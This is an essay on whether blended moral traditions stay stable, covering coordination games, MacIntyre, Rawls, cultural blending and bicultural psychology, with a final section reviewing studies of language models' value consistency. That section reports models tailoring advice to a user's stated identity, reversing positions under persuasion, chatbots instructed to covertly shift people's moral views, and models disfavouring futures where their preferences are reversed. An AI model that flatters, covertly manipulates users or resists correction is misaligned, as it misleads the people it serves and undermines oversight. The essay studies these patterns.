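People could adopt a composite of many traditions and still drop it as soon as it became inconvenient. Nobody has studied a community that lived by such a composite for several generations, so arguments about its stability rest on theory and indirect evidence from people with ordinary mixtures of beliefs. Game theory and MacIntyre's account of tradition give reasons to expect a composite to be fragile, but Rawls's political philosophy gives reasons to think some would last.

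### Norms that pay only when others share them

Suppose Hill families settle injuries with a payment and River families with a public apology. When one family's goats trample another's crops, the quarrel ends only if both expect the same kind of settlement, since a River family takes money without an apology as an insult. A payment that both expect is worth 3 to each side, an apology that both expect is worth 2, and a mismatch is worth nothing.

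The two communities then begin to trade and intermarry, so anyone may quarrel with anyone. If a share p of the population settles quarrels by payment, a person who does the same gains 3p on average, and a person who settles by apology gains 2(1 − p). These gains are equal when p is 0.4. People adopt the method that gains them more, so payment spreads if more than 40% of people use it, and apology spreads if fewer do.

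Suppose each generation takes up the two customs in proportion to their followers' total gains. From an even split, the share using payment rises to 60%, 77%, 94% and then more than 99%. From a start of 35%, it falls to 30%, 22% and 11%. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses this kind of process, called replicator dynamics, as a way for one norm to take over a population. A population at exactly 40% could stay there in principle, but if a few families changed their minds, the share would start to rise or fall.

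People who blend the customs individually do no better. If everyone tosses a coin before each quarrel, both sides choose payment, which gains them 3 each, a quarter of the time, and apology, which gains them 2 each, another quarter of the time. The average gain is 3/4 + 2/4 = 1.25, less than the 2 they would get if everyone always apologised. People would also have a reason to abandon the blend, because someone who always chose payment among coin-tossers would average 1.5.

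The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of such customs in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he defined a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. People follow it because they expect others to, and would follow a different one if others did. The economist Robert Sugden added that an established convention can persist when some people try to introduce another. A custom of payment is secure where nearly everyone follows it, and so is a custom of apology, but an even mixture of the two is close to the tipping point.

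*The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) finds the same pattern in history. In the early 1960s, a change in American law made the expected benefits about the same for anyone who retired between 62 and 65, yet retirements still spiked at 65 well into the 1990s. When norms do change, they tend to change fast. Foot binding lasted for many centuries in China, then almost disappeared within a generation. A living tradition can therefore keep a custom for a long time and then lose it suddenly, so its long record does not show how close it is to a tipping point.

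All this assumes that there is no middle option and that every mismatch is equally bad, but some values are a matter of degree. Suppose that Hill expects a bereaved family to stay at home for ten days and River expects none, and that the friction between two families equals the square of the gap between their expectations, in days. In an evenly divided population, a family with either view has an average friction of 50, because half the families it meets share its view and the other half differ by ten days. A family that expects five days always meets a gap of five, so its friction is 25. Because small differences cause disproportionately little friction, people would drift towards the middle, and five days could become a convention as secure as the two it replaced.

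We also learn little from the game about values that do not depend on matching. An employer who refuses to beat his servants does them good even if all his neighbours beat theirs. People have long disagreed about how much of morality is conventional. *Conventions* observes that most people accept that money and language are conventional but object when philosophers such as David Hume extend the idea to ethics or religion. Others treat conventionality as a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor expects almost everything to be at least a little conventional. On her scale, rules about how to greet elders are probably far more conventional than rules against cruelty.

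### Switching on a shared signal

Hill and River can keep both customs if everyone can tell which one applies. Suppose they settle by payment when the damage happened on Hill's land and by apology when it happened on River's. If half the quarrels arise in each place, the average gain is half of 3 plus half of 2, or 2.5, which is twice what the coin-tossers get.

Nobody gains by ignoring the rule. On River's land, someone who offers money instead of an apology gets 0 instead of 2, although payment would be worth more if everyone used it. This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, in which each person does best by following the signal if the others do too.

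The rule is stable because it keeps each place far from its tipping point. Apology remains the better choice on River's land until more than 40% of people there switch to payment, and payment remains better on Hill's land until more than 60% switch to apology. An unsignalled blend mixes the customs in every quarrel, so a small shift can tip the whole population.

Everyone would gain 3 if both communities always used payment, so on these figures the signal is only second best. The case for the signal is stronger when each side prefers its own custom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets 2 at their favourite, 1 at the other, and nothing if they fail to meet. If they choose independently, with probabilities that neither would gain by changing, each averages two thirds. If they both follow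 one coin toss, each averages one and a half, and they don't always go to the same person's favourite.

Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, had people play a game like this in pairs. The two players earned 9 and 3 if they matched on one option, 3 and 9 if they matched on the other, and nothing otherwise. Players who mixed independently would average 9/4 each, and players who followed a shared random signal would average 6. Groups whose signals named the options coordinated more easily than groups shown meaningless symbols, but people also learned to use the symbols, and different groups gave the same symbols different meanings. Players who kept the same partner throughout often ignored the signal and alternated between the two options, which also averages 6 each.

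People and simulated agents do not always follow signals, though. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, found that people were less willing to follow a recommendation that left one player with less than the other, even if both had equal chances beforehand. Lee-Penagos (2016), in *Learning to Coordinate*, simulated simple adaptive agents that rarely settled on a correlated equilibrium when a signal was available, though they found other ways to coordinate. A driver with a green light goes because she infers that the other driver sees red and will stop. In Puelma Touzel's model, people have reason to follow a signal only if the temptation to exploit others' obedience is not too strong.

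The signal can also be part of what a tradition protects. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018) discusses a rule under which people fight for something when they are hosts and yield when they are visitors. The rule prevents damaging fights even when both sides value the thing equally, so norms of ownership may have arisen as such conventions. If Hill and River disputed the border between them, they could not use this rule to settle it, because they would disagree about who was the host.

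In Puelma Touzel's account, a norm has two parts, one that prescribes what to do and another that describes what the other person will do. Biologists Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay proved in 2019 that a norm can be evolutionarily stable only if the two parts fit together. Item-by-item averaging can combine parts that don't fit. If one majority of communities holds that people should offer payment, and a different majority holds that they should expect an apology, the composite includes both. Everyone who followed it would offer payment and wait for an apology, so their quarrels would go unresolved.

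### Fragments and crises

A composite may fit together well enough for daily use and still lack the reasons that once supported its answers. MacIntyre's 1981 book *After Virtue* begins with a story about this. In Malik's retelling (*a book in progress part 18*, 2012), people try to revive science after a disaster has left only scraps of it. They memorize the surviving parts of the periodic table and argue about relativity and phlogiston, but no one understands the beliefs that gave those words their meaning or notices that this understanding is missing.

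MacIntyre thought something similar had happened to modern moral language. Replying to critics, MacIntyre (2008) says that the book starts from today's widespread moral disagreement and people's inability to resolve it. In his view, people appeal to rights, duty and virtue without the shared way of life that once settled how to use these words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sees the result as a culture in which people use moral language to manipulate one another while appearing to state objective truths.

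If he is right, a composite would have the same weakness from the start. Suppose it rates obedience to parents at 6 out of 10, and then most parents come to depend on money their daughters earn abroad. Hill's elders can ask why children owed obedience in the first place. If they conclude it was because parents provided for them, they can decide the duty is now mutual. The composite contains only a rating, with no reason that people could extend to the new case, so they can adjust it only by taking another survey or borrowing an argument from one of its sources.

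MacIntyre developed this idea in his later books. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* explains that a tradition makes progress by solving problems that arise within its own point of view, and falls into an "epistemological crisis" when it cannot solve one with its own resources. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he sets three conditions for recovery. The new ideas must solve the problem, explain why the old ones failed, and keep some continuity with the beliefs that defined the tradition. Hill's elders meet all three if they can show that obedience was always a return for care and that their grandparents had mistaken the custom for its purpose.

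MacIntyre also allows that a tradition can be defeated by argument. Its members may find that a rival explains their failure better than they can, and then they have good reason to join the rival. He counts this kind of instability in a tradition's favour.

MacIntyre's favourite example weakens the case against composites. Thomas Aquinas combined Aristotle's philosophy with Augustine's Christian theology, and MacIntyre treats the result as a great achievement of a living tradition. Aquinas reworked both sources until objections based on one could be answered from the other. It may therefore be useful to distinguish combining traditions through argument from averaging their answers.

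The philosopher Jeffrey Stout answered MacIntyre in *Ethics after Babel* (1988). According to EBSCO's *Ethics After Babel by Jeffrey Stout*, he argues that moral disagreement can enrich a society because people can combine ideas from different ethical traditions. He calls this moral bricolage, from the French word for making something out of whatever materials are at hand. In his view, most ethical thinkers, including Aquinas, have worked this way, so borrowing does not by itself show that a moral language has become incoherent.

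Stout also draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson. To recognise that a stranger disagrees with us about cruelty, we must share enough beliefs with her to know that she is talking about cruelty. So if traditions can disagree, they share some beliefs from which they can argue, and a composite can draw on those beliefs.

Quirk, in *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism*, accepts most of this argument about meaning but denies that it answers MacIntyre, because people may understand one another perfectly and still have no agreed way to decide who is right. The objection seems sound as far as it goes. Hill and River both understand what it means to owe a parent obedience, but that does not settle whether a child owes it.

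*Beyond Theologies of Resentment* (2006) summarises Stout's later book, *Democracy and Tradition*, as arguing that modern democracy is itself a tradition, richer than either its critics or its liberal defenders recognise. If so, a composite could over time acquire the debates, precedents and teachers it lacked at first. Other critics reply that democratic ideals still depend on older religious and philosophical traditions for their justification. The dispute matters most for values whose meaning lies in a practice, such as chastity in a monastery or honour in a warrior clan, where a questionnaire score preserves the least meaning.

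### A truce and an overlapping consensus

Different traditions can also support the same principle for different reasons, which may make the principle more secure. The political philosopher John Rawls built his later work on this possibility. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, he asks how a constitutional democracy could last across generations when its citizens disagree about religion and the good life. He argues that agreement based only on individual or group interests cannot be stable. He calls such an agreement a *modus vivendi*, a truce that depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies".

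John Rawls's example of an unstable agreement is toleration between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe. Each side thought that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, and accepted toleration only because it could not win. If either had become dominant, it would have had no reason to keep tolerating the other. In what Rawls calls an overlapping consensus, each group endorses the principle for reasons found in its own beliefs, and would keep to it even if it gained enough power to break it.

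Suppose that two traditions, Hill and River, agree to let people choose their own religion. If the agreement is only a truce, it lasts while the two are equally strong and is in danger once Hill has 70% of the population. But if Hill's scripture teaches that forced worship is worthless, and River's elders teach that each household answers for its own gods, Hill's growth gives neither of them a reason to abandon the agreement. Rawls treats whether a consensus would survive such shifts in power as a test of whether it is more than a truce.

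A principle that several traditions support on separate grounds can survive an argument that defeats one of those grounds. Suppose that three traditions support a principle, and that each one's ground has a 10% chance of collapsing within a century, independently of the others. The chance that all three collapse is 0.1³, or 0.1%, compared with 10% for a principle that rests on a single ground. But the chance that at least one of the three collapses is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so a composite that needs every tradition's support is more fragile than a single tradition. Separate grounds also help less if one cause, such as the decline of religion, weakens all three.

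Toleration can give both Hill and River what they wanted even if neither is wrong about the other's gods, whereas the agreement about Mongin's bridge was bound to disappoint one of the two groups.

Rawls (1989), in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, claims that people with different moral outlooks can agree on a political conception of justice. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus Revisited* explains that he did not expect or seek such agreement about what is good for human beings more generally, because reasonable people judge these questions differently. His argument therefore gives some support to a composite of views on fair trials or freedom of worship, but none to one on marriage, diet or the existence of God.

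An average also differs from an overlapping consensus, which contains only what every community accepts, because the centroid includes a position on every question. Hill, Coast and River, for example, had no unanimous answer on duty, scope or spouse, even though there was a majority answer on each. Curry's seven widely approved kinds of cooperation suggest that real traditions overlap more than this, at least when nobody has to rank the seven.

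Truces may be more durable than Rawls believed. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, challenges his view that prudence is narrowly selfish and cannot motivate restraint or cooperation. The game of payment and apology partly supports her, since people who care only about their own gains have good reason to keep following an established rule. But they keep following it only while the gains stay roughly the same. If Hill became strong enough to seize River's land without a quarrel, it would no longer need a settlement.

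### What repeated averaging does to variety

Students of cultural evolution ask what happens when each generation forms its values by blending those of the last. Suppose that each child adopts the average of two adults chosen at random. If adults' scores have a variance of V (the average squared distance from the mean), the variance of the children's scores is

(V + V)/4 = V/2.

When each child's traits are the average of two parents' traits, the mean stays the same but the variation halves each generation. After ten generations, less than a thousandth of it is left. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher used this result to show why biological inheritance could not work by blending, since natural selection would soon run out of differences to act on. In the 1980s, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied blending as a possible form of cultural inheritance, where it is more plausible because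 people do learn from several others and settle somewhere between them.

Blending makes a population's values more stable. Imagine that a newcomer who scores 10 on some value joins a community where everyone else scores 6, and that she and her descendants have children with locals. If each child's score is the average of the parents' scores, her child scores 8, her grandchild 7 and her great-grandchild 6.5. A reformer's views would fade in the same way as a demagogue's.

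Averaging also leaves the community less able to adapt. Suppose scores for thrift follow a bell curve with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and people who score above 9 do better in a famine. About one person in 15 scores that high. After two generations of averaging, the standard deviation is 1 and only about one in 740 does, so the rest have far fewer people to learn from. A model in *How does stochasticity in learning impact the accumulation of knowledge* gives a similar result for knowledge, because cultural selection is stronger when there is more variation for it to act on.

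Real learners do not average so precisely. *How subcultures emerge* describes models in which a child's score varies randomly around the parents' mean. If this randomness has a variance of N, the population's variance V settles at 2N, where V = V/2 + N, instead of falling to zero. People also tend to learn from people like themselves. If the scores of the two adults a child learns from correlate at 0.8, each generation keeps 90% of the variance instead of 50%. Communities that mostly teach their own children preserve their differences in this way.

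If every country's average moved to the world average, and its citizens stayed as spread out around it as before, a single act of averaging would remove only the variation between countries. On Palikot and colleagues' figures, that is 9% of the total for questions about science and 31% for questions about sexuality. Most of the loss in Fisher's model comes from blending people with one another, generation after generation, which a composite would cause only if people used it to bring up their children.

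Traditions can be combined by recombining their practices instead of averaging them. *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* reports simulations in which people inherit a repertoire of practices by recombining parts of other people's. These populations kept a wider variety of repertoires and came to favour "good mixers", practices that worked well in many combinations. A practice that works very well in one setting but badly elsewhere may therefore be replaced by a more adaptable one. A composite made this way might keep general virtues such as honesty and lose a specialised discipline such as fasting.

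A historical merger of traditions can look like a blend or like a set of separate choices. *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution* gives the example of a colonised indigenous group whose religion comes to mix its own beliefs with Christian ones. One can call the result a blend, or say that people adopted some Christian beliefs and kept their own on other points. The averaging model suits values that vary by degree, such as strictness or generosity, better than beliefs that people either hold or reject.

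### Are tightly connected beliefs harder to change?

MacIntyre's argument implies that a value is more secure when other values support it. Psychologists have a testable version of this idea, in which they represent a person's beliefs as a network, with links between beliefs that tend to go together. According to the connectivity hypothesis, described in *Anti-roma Bias (Stereotypes, Prejudice, Behavioral Tendencies)*, people with stronger attitudes have more tightly linked networks. A strong attitude is one that lasts, resists change and influences behaviour.

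A living tradition may be more stable than a composite because its beliefs are connected. *Opinion Polarization in Human Communities Can Emerge as a Natural Consequence* explains that people try to hold beliefs that support each other or are at least independent, and that conflicts between beliefs cause a discomfort they try to reduce. A member of Hill who begins to doubt that children must accept an arranged marriage also has to doubt her beliefs about obedience and its scope, and the discomfort may push her back to her original view. Someone with only a composite's separate answers could change one of them without that discomfort.

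The direct evidence is thinner. *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs* measured how much people's beliefs about genetically modified food and childhood vaccines conflicted with the rest of their belief network, then tested whether people with more conflict changed their minds more. Between two rounds of the survey, the correlation was only 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in change. Prediction was somewhat better within a single round. The paper suggests that loosely linked beliefs drift more or less at random over longer periods. That would count against a composite's stability, but the paper offers this idea to explain a weak result and did not test it separately.

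Other evidence shows who has connected beliefs, but not whether those beliefs last. *The structure of mass political belief systems* cites two earlier studies in which well-informed voters had more tightly connected political beliefs than poorly informed ones. Converse had similarly found that politicians' beliefs were more tightly connected than the public's. Knowledge and interest could make a person's opinions both more connected and more durable, even if the connections themselves do not help the opinions last.

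Tight links can also spread a change. If Hill's members accept arranged marriage only because they believe in obedience, an argument that destroys that belief also ends their acceptance of arranged marriage. When values are loosely connected, the rest would survive the loss of any one. A tightly linked tradition may therefore resist small challenges well but suffer more from a challenge to its foundations, much as Young's customs hold for centuries and then collapse. This contrast applies better to religious and philosophical doctrines, which have foundations to attack, than to manners, which mostly do not.

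### People with two cultures

People who have lived with more than one tradition since childhood offer the closest human test of whether switching or merging can last. Psychologists Ying-yi Hong, Michael Morris and colleagues studied switching in Hong Kong, where Chinese and Western influences meet. In work published in 2000, they showed students pictures associated with one culture or the other, then asked why a fish was swimming apart from its group. After seeing Chinese pictures, students more often pointed to outside causes, such as pressure from the other fish. After seeing American pictures, they more often pointed to the fish itself. The Chinese pictures also increased their support for Chinese values.

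In *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with three groups. The scale runs from 1 to 5, and a higher score means that people attributed the fish's behaviour more to its own character.

| Group | Number of people | After American pictures | After landscapes | After Chinese pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Hong Kong | 107 | 3.24 | 3.07 | 2.70 |
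| Students in mainland China | 272 | 3.33 | 3.20 | 2.96 |
| Mainland adults born before 1978 | 258 | 3.00 | 2.93 | 2.89 |

Both groups of students switched, while the differences among older adults were small enough to be chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that people must have real exposure to a culture before its symbols can bring out its way of thinking. The older adults had much less exposure because they grew up before China opened its economy. But the two generations also differ in age and education, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. Explaining a fish's movements is also quite different from judging a disobedient child.

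This kind of switching resembles a correlated equilibrium, in which a flag or a famous face serves the same role as the border between Hill and River. The person's rule for choosing stays the same while her answers change. This makes her adaptable in a city with two communities, but it also lets whoever controls the cues influence what she says. If a test showed her Chinese pictures one day and American ones the next, she could appear unstable even though she was following a consistent rule.

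Other people merge their cultures. Wang and colleagues describe work by Lee Martin and Bo Shao that compared people immersed in two cultures from early childhood with people who met their second culture later, such as international students. The later group's explanations changed with the pictures they saw, while the early group gave the same kind of explanation regardless of the pictures. Martin and Shao suggest that early mixing produces a single hybrid way of thinking. If so, individuals can hold a composite, and it can resist at least one weak form of pressure better than two separate cultures do. But the Hong Kong students also met Western culture early and still switched, so early exposure cannot be the whole explanation.

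Merging traditions in a family also differs from averaging survey scores. A child with a Chinese mother and an Italian father learns from two people who have to agree on what happens at dinner, and who correct her when she gets it wrong. Nobody has measured whether people raised this way pass their mixed values on to their children, or whether those children return to one of the original cultures.

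Switching between cultural frames can have drawbacks even where it works. *The Potential Cost of Cultural Fit* reports that bicultural people in the United States and Canada may seem less authentic, to themselves and to others, when they switch, because Western culture expects people to behave consistently. The effect probably depends on the value involved. Few people would distrust a woman who bows to her grandmother and shakes hands with her manager, but people might distrust her if she condemned bribery in one language and defended it in the other.

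## Do language models' values hold under pressure?

Researchers can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times and change one detail each time, which they can't do with a village or a bicultural student. Some changes are trivial, such as reversing the order of the answers, and others put strong pressure on the model, such as ten rounds of argument. The trivial changes come first, because if they alter a model's answers, a change after an argument may not be due to the argument.

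### Rewording the question

Early models failed simple tests. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) describes asking Google's LaMDA about the importance of family in May 2022. The model gave inconsistent answers when she replaced "important" with "not important" or "unimportant". Averaging over several wordings of each question gave her more reliable results, though an average can hide how much the separate answers disagree.

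Newer models still react to details that should not matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models for verdicts on everyday conflicts, then made small edits to the stories. Adding a trivial detail reversed 6.9% of verdicts. One such detail was that a conversation about an inheritance took place "while we were having breakfast".

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test three assumptions behind survey studies of models' cultural values.

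Stability is the assumption that a model's cultural leaning stays the same when only the format of the question changes. The researchers asked 180 opinion questions, listed the answers in rising or falling order, and had the models reply with either a number or the full text of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the same survey data. Models then chose between cover letters that differed in tone, such as individualist and collectivist versions of the same letter. Requiring a reason before the rating significantly changed three of the six preferences measured. The assumption failed, although preferences about inequality of power hardly moved.

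People's answers also depend on the format of a survey, and the researchers borrowed several of the changes they tested from studies of people. They compared the models' shifts with differences between countries, so their results don't show whether a person's answers would have shifted less.

Extrapolability is the assumption that a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will also agree with it on others. The models answered Hofstede's survey as if they were people from 65 countries, and the researchers grouped the countries by their scores. Groups based on one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions matched the groups based on all six little better than chance. But the same was true of the real countries' scores, so this failure is better evidence about the surveys than about the models.

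Steerability is the assumption that a prompt can make a model reliably take on a particular culture's views. The researchers asked models to answer as people from 15 countries. With a simple instruction, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as those were from each other. A prompt that software had optimised using real survey answers reduced this to 1.94. Part of the gap is probably because a country's figures summarise many people, while a model picks one answer to each question. Even so, another country's answers would have been a better guide than the model's.

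### How coherent are models' preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about consistency. They made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the option labelled A would count as indifferent.

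They measured coherence in two main ways. One was to take three outcomes at random and check whether the model's preferences were circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random in each comparison would be circular a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible results are circular. The rate fell as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest.

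The other was to fit a utility function to the choices and see how well it predicted them. The function gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for wavering. The predicted probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If both variances are 1, a gap of 2 between the averages gives a 92% chance of choosing the better outcome, and a gap of 0.1 gives 53%. The predictions became more accurate as models grew. Larger models' utilities also became more similar to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text.

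One criticism is that the model was forced to choose. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's choices implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" every time. This undermines the claim that the model holds a firm ranking of nationalities, but it doesn't make the forced choices meaningless. Someone who says that two charities are equally good may still give to the same one whenever she has to choose, and an AI system that allocates aid may have no neutral option.

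Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a function to a fixed list of outcomes is easy, and that the real test is whether preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers a new clinic to a new road, for example, it should also prefer an excellent clinic to the road. They built 100 "value ladders" from Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. Each ladder has seven versions of one outcome, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed for a given ladder and comparison outcome if it never chose the ladder's outcome less often as that outcome became more desirable.

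The average pass rate across 16 model versions was 59.5%. The table shows the pass rates of the models that the researchers tested both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 80% | 71% |
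| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |

Size made no consistent difference within the GPT-5.4 family. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot but helped the other models little, and GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning.

A model fails this test if its rate dips even slightly at any point. Seven different rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries, so a 59.5% pass rate is far from random. But a model also passes if its rate never changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate but the lowest share of comparisons with a reliable upward trend (58% with reasoning), so some of its success may come from choosing the same side whichever rung it saw.

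Both groups can be right about most of what they measured. Outcomes picked at random from a list of 500 usually differ a lot, and a model can rank them with few circular preferences. Neighbouring rungs differ only slightly, and in the formula a small gap makes a reversal likely. However, Ajayi and colleagues note that models tended to choose decisively, with rates close to 0 or 1, which suggests that the wording of each comparison tipped the choice. The models also picked the better of two rungs about 97% of the time when they saw both side by side. A model that ranks the excellent clinic above the good one, the good clinic above the road and the road above the excellent clinic has circular preferences, even if a random sample of outcomes would rarely expose them. The two groups still disagree about the effect of model size, which is hard to isolate because, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge,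 developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

Their results by subject bear on whether a model inherits contradictions from the traditions in its training text. Without reasoning, the average pass rate was 68% on questions about life and species but only 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing real moral disagreement. That would fit the large differences between countries on religion, but the evidence is slight because the test had only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom.

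### Telling the model where you are from

Users often mention their country, and this changes the advice they get. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a family is already planning the user's marriage to someone the user feels nothing for. He varied the language of the prompt and whether it included a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

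Answers to English prompts scored 4.23 on average when the prompt named no country and 3.71 when it named one. The drop was 1.21 standard deviations for Gemini, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.55 for Claude. If the scores follow a bell curve, Gemini's average answer with a country named was more collectivist than nearly nine in ten of its answers without one.

These figures are uncertain. Each model gave only ten answers to the prompt without a country, and the margin of error for Claude's effect includes zero. The judging models also had access to the user's country, so they may have scored the same advice differently for an Indian and an American.

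Jeripity Venkata calls GPT-5.4's behaviour "sycophancy to stated identity", because its advice changed with the country the user named and not significantly with the language. But the users in these prompts never objected to any advice, so the model had no demand to give in to. The country can also be relevant to good advice, since a daughter who refuses an arranged marriage may lose her family's support in one place and hardly upset them in another.

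The direction of the shifts also suggests adaptation. Naming India lowered the score to 3.05 and naming Germany raised it to 4.40, which would not happen if the model simply became more deferential whenever a user mentioned a nationality. But the model adapted badly to some countries. Naming Japan lowered the score to 3.50, although Japan was the most individualist of the ten countries on the World Values Survey questions used in the study. Jeripity Venkata thinks the models had learned an outdated stereotype.

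His comparison with the surveys is rough, though. India's survey score on women's careers is 1.00, the bottom of the scale, which would be the true average only if every Indian respondent had given the most collectivist answer possible. The survey scores therefore seem to be stretched, and the size of the gaps between them and the models' advice may be misleading.

A better test would have users ask about people from other countries. Suppose an Indian user asks what a Swedish friend should do about her parents' choice of husband. The advice should depend mainly on the friend's country if the model is adapting to circumstances, and on the user's country if it is tailoring its answer to please the user.

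### Insistence and argument

To measure whether a model gives way to pressure, researchers first need to know its answer before the user states a view. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a design for models that judge images. The model gives a verdict, the user disagrees without offering new evidence, and the researchers count how many verdicts the model reverses. If the user stated a view at the start, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model gave way or was unsure anyway.

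In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models with real arguments. They selected 30 moral dilemmas that models had written from principles in Michael Sandel's book *Justice*, and 30 borderline requests that one model had accepted and another refused. Two models from different developers argued for ten rounds, then answered the original question again. In a second version, only one model tried to persuade the other, using a set technique such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy.

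| Model | Changed sides after debate | Changed sides after one-sided persuasion with facts | Average movement after debate, on a 0–100 scale | Changed its action after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 73% | 29 | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 27% | 19 | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 24% | 13 | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | 38% | 18 | 24% |

The movement column shows how far a model's agreement with a statement moved from its first position. A 29-point move would take a model from 80, fairly firm agreement, to 51, nearly neutral. The last column comes from tasks in which the model had to act in a way that implied a view. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its stated opinions. Stated opinions changed early in the conversation, while changes in action kept growing over the ten rounds.

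These rates probably overstate how easily a model's moral views change. Half of the items were requests the model could accept or refuse, and changing its mind about whether to help isn't quite a change of values. The researchers also chose items on which models tend to disagree, which left out questions with obvious answers. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

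Geng and colleagues also have some evidence on whether models respond to good reasons, from an experiment in which models read political texts instead of debating. Grok 4, the most affected, changed 27% of its answers to political questions, generally in the direction of the texts. Blanking out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question did not consistently shrink the shifts, and giving the models only the relevant sentences did not consistently reproduce them. The models therefore seem to have responded more to the general slant of the texts than to particular facts or reasons, which is not much like the kind of revision that MacIntyre would count as progress.

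By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had been reversed. They point out that this does not show models resisting change. A model could rank such a future last and still change its position when challenged in a debate.

### Do people hold out better?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a similar experiment on 53 people. They rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgment and four with a chatbot that had no such instructions. The persuasive conversations moved people's ratings by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, towards both stricter and more lenient views. Two weeks later the shift had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1 standard deviations. Their ratings of the scenarios discussed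 with the other chatbot did not change, and participants did not realise that anyone was trying to persuade them.

These figures are not directly comparable with the percentages for models, because one study measured ratings and the other mostly counted changes of side. The human sample was also small. But shifts of this size are large by the standards of psychology, so the evidence gives no reason to think that people's moral judgments are much firmer than models' under similar treatment. People did not change their judgments of how severely to punish the wrongdoer, which suggests that they can change one opinion without changing related ones.

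The changes also differ in how long they last. The participants kept their new judgments for at least two weeks. A model's change depends on the text of the conversation, so a new conversation without that text starts from the original answers. A model's answers can therefore be quite unstable within one conversation but very stable across separate conversations over months. This difference will matter less as developers give models memory that carries over between conversations.

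### Long conversations without an argument

Values can also drift when nobody attacks them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked three models' internal activity for signs that they were leaving their usual helpful-assistant character. These signs appeared most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, while coding conversations generally stayed stable. Conversations about how to live therefore seem to be among those where a model's behaviour is least settled.

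Researchers disagree about where drift leads. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) instructed models in the first message to show either strong benevolence or its opposite, then asked them 100 questions. Answers in both groups drifted towards neutral. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift away from a user's instructions levels off after a while, and that reminders reduce it. That paper concerns instructions in general, so its findings may not apply to values that a model acquired in training.

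*Model vs. User* (2026) describes conversations in which researchers steered models towards a value the models did not favour by default. With some steering methods the value held or grew stronger, but with others the answers drifted back towards the default. Without steering, models expressed their preferred value strongly at first, then less strongly under the influence of the user's own values. This suggests that a tradition a model adopts at a user's request may be less secure than its default answers, because training has reinforced the defaults far more often.

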